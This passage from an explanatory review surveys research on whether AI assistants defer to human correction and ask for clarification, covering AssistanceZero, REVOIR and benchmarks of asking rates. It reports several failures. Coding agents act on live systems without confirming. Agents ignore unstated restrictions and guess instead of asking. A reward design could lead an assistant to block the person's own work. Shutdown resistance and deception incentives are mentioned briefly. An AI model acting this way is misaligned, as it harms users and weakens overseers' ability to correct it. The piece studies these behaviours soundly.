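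An agent could still doubt its own competence after it has stopped doubting its objective. *The Veto Variable* counts a goal as settled only if the agent also thinks that people's interventions can't correct its errors in pursuing it. An agent that was certain what Alice wanted might still expect her to notice a wrong date on the booking, which would give it a reason to let her check. How often AI agents will be settled in this sense is an open question, and the paper notes that nobody has tested the part about competence. This reason to defer would also weaken as the agent came to make fewer mistakes than the people checking its work.

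## Assistance games and language models in practice

Whether deference can last matters only for systems that defer. Researchers have built a few assistants that plan around estimates of what their users might want, and these accept correction or ask questions much as the theory predicts. Ordinary language models seldom ask when a request is unclear, and whether they ask is only loosely related to how uncertain they are.

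### A building assistant that cannot see the plan

Earlier assistance games had around ten possible objectives. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, created one with more than 10⁴⁰⁰. A person and an assistant build a house together in a simplified version of the video game Minecraft, and only the person can see the plan. The site has 11 × 10 × 10 positions, each empty or holding one of nine kinds of block. Both players gain a point whenever either brings the site one block closer to the plan, and lose a point whenever either moves it one block further from it. They can't talk, so the assistant has to work out the plan from what the person builds and breaks.

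No assistant could list 10⁴⁰⁰ hypotheses and update them one by one. Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO, a popular reinforcement learning method that adjusts an agent's behaviour directly according to the rewards it collects. Most of the blocks the assistant placed at first were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. They think PPO failed because the assistant had to learn to guess the plan while also learning to act on its guesses, and its rewards also depended on what the person did.

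AssistanceZero separates the two jobs. It extends AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go at a superhuman level by searching through possible moves. The search depends on what each move leads to and how good the result is. AssistanceZero has to predict both because the assistant can't see the plan.

1. A neural network reads the history of both players' actions and estimates, for each position on the site, the probability of each kind of block in the finished house.
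2. The same network predicts what the person will do next.
3. The program uses these predictions to search through sequences of its own actions and picks a promising one.
4. It acts, sees what the person does, and starts again.

During training, the program compares its predictions with the true plan and the person's actual moves, then adjusts the network. This takes far more games than people could play, so a simulated person plays instead. Simulated people that planned almost perfectly built much faster than real players and predicted their moves poorly. Others that imitated recordings of five real players predicted moves well but built too slowly. Laidlaw and colleagues chose one that combined imitation with planning.

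The table shows how the finished assistant did with this simulated person, on houses it had not seen in training.

| Assistant | Share of the house the assistant built | Blocks the simulated person placed or broke |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 245 |
| Predicts what a person would do next | 2.3% | 240 |
| The same, then trained to imitate an expert helper | 2.9% | 241 |
| AssistanceZero | 26.0% | 179 |

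The second row resembles a program that autocompletes code, and the third resembles the first stage of training a chatbot after it has learned to predict text. Laidlaw and colleagues did not compare AssistanceZero with full RLHF, partly because it was hard to judge whether a single action, such as a step to the left, was helpful. The results therefore don't show that assistance games beat the usual way of training language models.

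Real people also found the assistant useful. Each participant built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with the imitation-trained assistant, with AssistanceZero and with a human expert, in random order. On a five-point scale of helpfulness, the imitation-trained assistant averaged 1.7, AssistanceZero 3.1 and the expert 4.0. Participants placed and broke significantly fewer blocks with AssistanceZero than they did alone.

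They were particularly impressed by how the assistant responded to corrections. In one game it built the walls too high, and when the person broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others. Nobody had written a reward for accepting correction, but the broken block was evidence about the person's plan, just as Alice's refusal is evidence about the hotel.

This depends on the shared reward. To make PPO's score less noisy, Laidlaw and colleagues also tried rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks. They warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might gain by stopping the person from building so that it could place the blocks itself.

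### Deciding whether to ask

Most assistants can ask a question instead of waiting for a correction. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes REVOIR, a program that uses a language model to estimate the value of information during a conversation. At each turn, REVOIR goes through five steps.

1. The language model proposes several intents that the user might have, such as "wants an omelette made with non-dairy milk". It scores how well each one fits the conversation, and the scores become weights.
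2. The language model suggests possible actions and rates each one against every intent. The best weighted average is the value of acting now.
3. It suggests possible questions. For each question, it imagines a user with one of the intents, writes the answer that user would give, updates the weights and works out how good the best action would then be.
4. REVOIR averages these results over the intents and subtracts a cost for the user's time in reading the question and answering it.
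5. It asks the best question if that is worth more than acting now, and otherwise acts.

Suppose REVOIR gives non-dairy milk a weight of 60% and ordinary milk 40%. The right milk has a value of 1, the wrong milk has a value of 0, and asking the user a question lowers the value by 0.1. Acting now has an expected value of 0.6 and asking first has an expected value of 0.9, so REVOIR asks. If one option had a weight of 95%, acting now would have an expected value of 0.95, and REVOIR would act without asking.

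The calculation changes if the user can correct a mistake afterwards. If a correction also lowers the payoff by 0.1, acting first is worth 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.96, because the user has to speak up only when the guess is wrong. In tests with ambiguous factual questions, letting users correct an answer led REVOIR to ask less and to need fewer questions and corrections in total, while every other method needed more. Acting first makes sense only if the user will notice a mistake and can still undo it.

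Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also tested REVOIR on simulated cooking tasks, in which each user has hidden preferences, such as having drinks served first. REVOIR satisfied 59% of these preferences for types of user it had seen examples of and 56% for new types. A model that other researchers had fine-tuned to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions as REVOIR. An assistant that always asked satisfied about six percentage points fewer than REVOIR. Without any examples, REVOIR satisfied about 50%, roughly the same as the assistant that always asked, and it asked an eleventh as many questions.

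The value of a question also differs from the amount of uncertainty it removes. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues built a variant of REVOIR that chose questions by how much they would reveal about the user's intent. On the factual questions, the variant was about as accurate as the original but asked the user more questions, because some of what it learned made no difference to the answer.

More reasoning did not have the same effect. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues prompted OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini to alternate between reasoning and acting, it asked fewer questions as they raised its reasoning effort, and very few above the "low" setting. Its accuracy improved only slightly and unevenly. They found similar trends in other reasoning models, which seemed to use the extra effort to improve their answers rather than to check whether they had understood the question.

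Language models simulated all of REVOIR's users, and the cooking tests used Llama-3.1-70B, which is now an old model. REVOIR also looks only one question ahead, so it can miss the value of a question that is useful only in combination with another.

### How often language models ask

The newest measurements of how often agents ask for clarification come from *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which tested five models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.3, on 48 computer tasks. Each task had one full version and six with something vague or missing. Each model worked in four harnesses, the programs that supply a model with context and run its tools. In three of the harnesses, the agents asked for clarification in 8.5% to 10.7% of the incomplete tasks, and in the fourth they asked in 26.6%.

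Nobody answered the agent's questions. To estimate how much answers would have helped, Huang and colleagues took each run in which the agent asked a question and replaced its result with the average result for the full version of the task.

| What the instructions left out | Finished the task | Kept to the restrictions | Did both | Did both, if someone had answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
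| The goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context, such as which data to use | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Restrictions on what the agent may do | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0% | 3.2% |

The gains in the last column imply that the agents asked in at least 24% of the runs with a missing goal, but probably in only about 4% of those with missing restrictions. They asked when they couldn't proceed with the task, but seldom when they could finish it in a way that somebody might object to. An agent that was unsure of its objective would allow for restrictions it hadn't been told about, much as a new employee checks which files are private, though it is a little unfair to expect an agent to follow a rule that nobody has told it.

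The harness can matter as much as the model in how often a coding agent asks questions. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, found that OpenAI's Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs in OpenAI's own harness but only 10.5% in another. They suspect OpenAI's harness makes asking easier by providing a tool for it. Models also differed greatly, with DeepSeek-v4 asking in 1.7% of runs and Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 in about 40%.

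Agents that write research reports behave similarly. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, removed details such as a time period or a technical term from research questions and gave the questions to three agents, one of which used GPT-5.4. The agents usually showed no sign of noticing the missing details. When they did notice, they mostly stated an assumption and carried on. Their citations were as accurate as with the full questions, but their reports answered the original questions less well. Their searches also used less of the user's wording and more terms that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agents had read, which suggests that they filled the gaps with whatever their training made likely.

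### Whether questions follow the model's doubts

A low rate of asking would be reasonable if models asked in the right cases. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) tested this with a puzzle in which a person describes a piece and a model has to pick it out of 24. They asked GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 separately how likely each piece was to be the right one. As the descriptions went from very detailed to vague, the models reported more uncertainty and their error rate rose from 0% to 77%. Yet the models asked for clarification on only 3.5% to 16.7% of turns.

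The models' reported uncertainty was also an unreliable guide to their mistakes. Adding similar-looking pieces raised the error rate from 19% to 50% but hardly changed the reported uncertainty. When a wrong choice was compared with a right one, the models had been less sure of the wrong one only 55% to 66% of the time, against 50% by chance. An agent with these probabilities would still ask in the wrong places, even if it followed the value of information perfectly.

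Other tests found the same partial connection. Ali, Sieker and colleagues (2026), in *Reference Games as a Testbed for the Alignment of Model Uncertainty*, told models to ask whenever they were unsure which of three coloured grids a person meant. GPT-5-mini asked about 6% of the easiest cases and 17% of the harder ones. When it had to answer without asking, it was right in 71% of the cases it had asked about, compared with 91% overall. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL-72B asked more often, but how often it asked depended little on difficulty. Fewer than half of its questions were relevant, and its accuracy didn't improve when a person answered them.

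Models may also recognise that a question is ambiguous without asking for clarification. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, found that most of the older models they tested could recognise an ambiguous question when told to look for ambiguity, though part of this apparent skill came from a tendency to call questions ambiguous, including many clear ones. When given only the question, these models asked for clarification in at most about 5% of cases.

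Changing the prompt can bring out some of this knowledge. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) had agents report their confidence in the next action separately from their uncertainty about the request, and made them ask the user when that uncertainty passed a threshold. On household tasks, this method scored 73% higher than a single confidence number on a combined measure of catching incomplete requests and avoiding needless questions. The improvement makes sense, since an agent may be unsure of an action only because the task is hard, and then asking the user won't help. But self-reports are still weak evidence. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) tested four models and found that agents' stated confidence didn't consistently predict success better than the number of steps they had taken.

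People find it harder to correct a model when its messages don't express its uncertainty. Poelitz and colleagues showed 210 people recordings of the puzzle. When participants could read only the model's usual messages, which often repeated the instruction, they accepted 78% of wrong choices. Precise descriptions, with a warning on the turns where the choice was wrong, reduced this to 36%. Warnings based on the model's uncertainty could do more harm than good, because many appeared on turns where the choice was correct. The off-switch argument assumes that the person's decision tracks the true objective (premise 3), and in this study that depended heavily on the model's messages.

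### Holding uncertainty or imitating it

Laidlaw and colleagues blame the lack of questions partly on RLHF. Suppose Alice asks an assistant to write to Sam about a party, and both her boss and her nephew are called Sam. A judge who sees only the first reply might give 1 to a message for the right Sam, 0 to a message for the wrong one, and 0.3 to a question, because it leaves the message unwritten. If each Sam is equally likely, guessing scores 0.5 on average, so training favours guessing. A judge who saw the whole conversation would give asking almost 1.

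Developers can make a model ask for clarification more often by rewarding its questions directly. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) trained a model with a bonus or penalty for asking, depending on whether the request was labeled ambiguous. A second reward measures how much the user's reply helps a fixed model find the right answer. *CLEAT* (2026) reports another trained agent that asked for clarification on 85.6% of vague instructions and judged correctly whether to ask in 84% of all cases. So the low rates of asking in ordinary models come largely from how developers train them.

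Simply telling agents to ask more questions works less well. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) found that agents writing database queries often stopped asking questions before resolving every ambiguity. When they were told to ask ten, roughly five addressed a real ambiguity, three concerned unimportant matters and two were questions the user couldn't answer.

A model trained with a bonus for asking questions could ask whenever Rob would and still have no doubt about its objective, because a fixed reward can reproduce an uncertain agent's behaviour. Frequent asking is therefore poor evidence that a model is uncertain about its objective. Better evidence would be that the model asks when it is itself in doubt, that its next action depends on the answers, and that it asks in situations unlike those in its training. Measurements so far give only weak support for the first of these.

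It also matters what the model is uncertain about. The puzzle experiments suggest that language models represent, roughly, what a person might mean by a request, which is uncertainty about the user's immediate goal. Training on a single learned reward gives a model no comparable reason to doubt the standard it is judged by, because the same reward model scores every answer. Ensembles of reward models don't change this, because the uncertainty stays in the training process. But a finished model may not be pursuing its training reward, so its training doesn't settle what it now takes its objective to be.

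I don't think a system has to calculate with an explicit list of hypotheses to count as uncertain. When Laidlaw and colleagues switched off AssistanceZero's search after training, its network did just as well with simulated people. It had learned to act sensibly under uncertainty because its reward in training depended on a plan that was hidden from it and changed from game to game. REVOIR does keep an explicit list, but an ordinary language model writes it. An intent that the model leaves out gets no weight, so premise 1 can fail here too.

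Laidlaw and colleagues propose training language models in the same way as AssistanceZero. One model would play a user with a hidden task, the assistant would talk to it, and another model would judge the finished conversation against the task description. The assistant would then have a reason to ask about the task, and less reason to deceive the user, because the judge's score wouldn't depend on what the user believed. For a coding assistant, the hidden objective could be a set of tests that the program has to pass. But the assistant would be uncertain only about which task it had, and would still take the judge's standard for success as given.

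A developer could also tell a model that its values may be mistaken, and that this is a reason to accept correction. A model trained on such a statement might come to reason that way, or it might only learn to repeat the words and accept correction out of habit. The habit could be safer, because a model that defers out of real doubt has less reason to defer as it becomes more confident, while a habit might persist.

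### When a mistake would be costly

Rob has more reason to defer when a mistake would do more harm, and Ji and colleagues tested whether coding agents are cautious in the same way. They wrote 2,208 versions of 69 maintenance tasks, such as deleting old branches of a code repository or restarting a service. In some versions the task was on an isolated system, and in others it was on a shared or live one, where a mistake would affect other people and nobody could undo it. The agents acted in 65.5% of the versions on isolated systems and 64.0% of those on shared or live ones. When they acted, they were about equally likely to do the right thing in both.

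The agents did ask more when an instruction fitted several objects, such as "the old one". Ji and colleagues suggest that an unclear target gives an agent an obvious question to ask, while danger alone doesn't. The agents still guessed too often. With the least specific targets, only 8.6% of the runs in which they acted were fully correct, compared with 67.9% when the instruction named the object exactly.

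These results are a warning about smaller models and may not hold for the strongest ones. The stakes existed only in the wording of the instructions, and the agents ran in a mode that let them act without confirmation, which they may have taken as permission.

The experiments with AssistanceZero and REVOIR provide even less evidence about high stakes. In the building game, placing a wrong block loses a point, and breaking it wins the point back. REVOIR's tasks are scored between 0 and 1, so apart from wasting the user's time, the worst action is no worse than doing nothing. The off-switch argument depends on the agent thinking its action might do real harm (premise 2), and neither system had to consider that.

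Neither system could bypass a person's veto, and neither had private evidence that would make the person's answer unnecessary. Separate tests of shutdown resistance measure whether models obey a request to stop, but they generally don't show whether a model obeys because it is unsure of its objective. To find out, researchers would have to hold an agent's uncertainty about its objective constant while raising the harm a mistake could do, and let the agent choose whether to give a person the final say.
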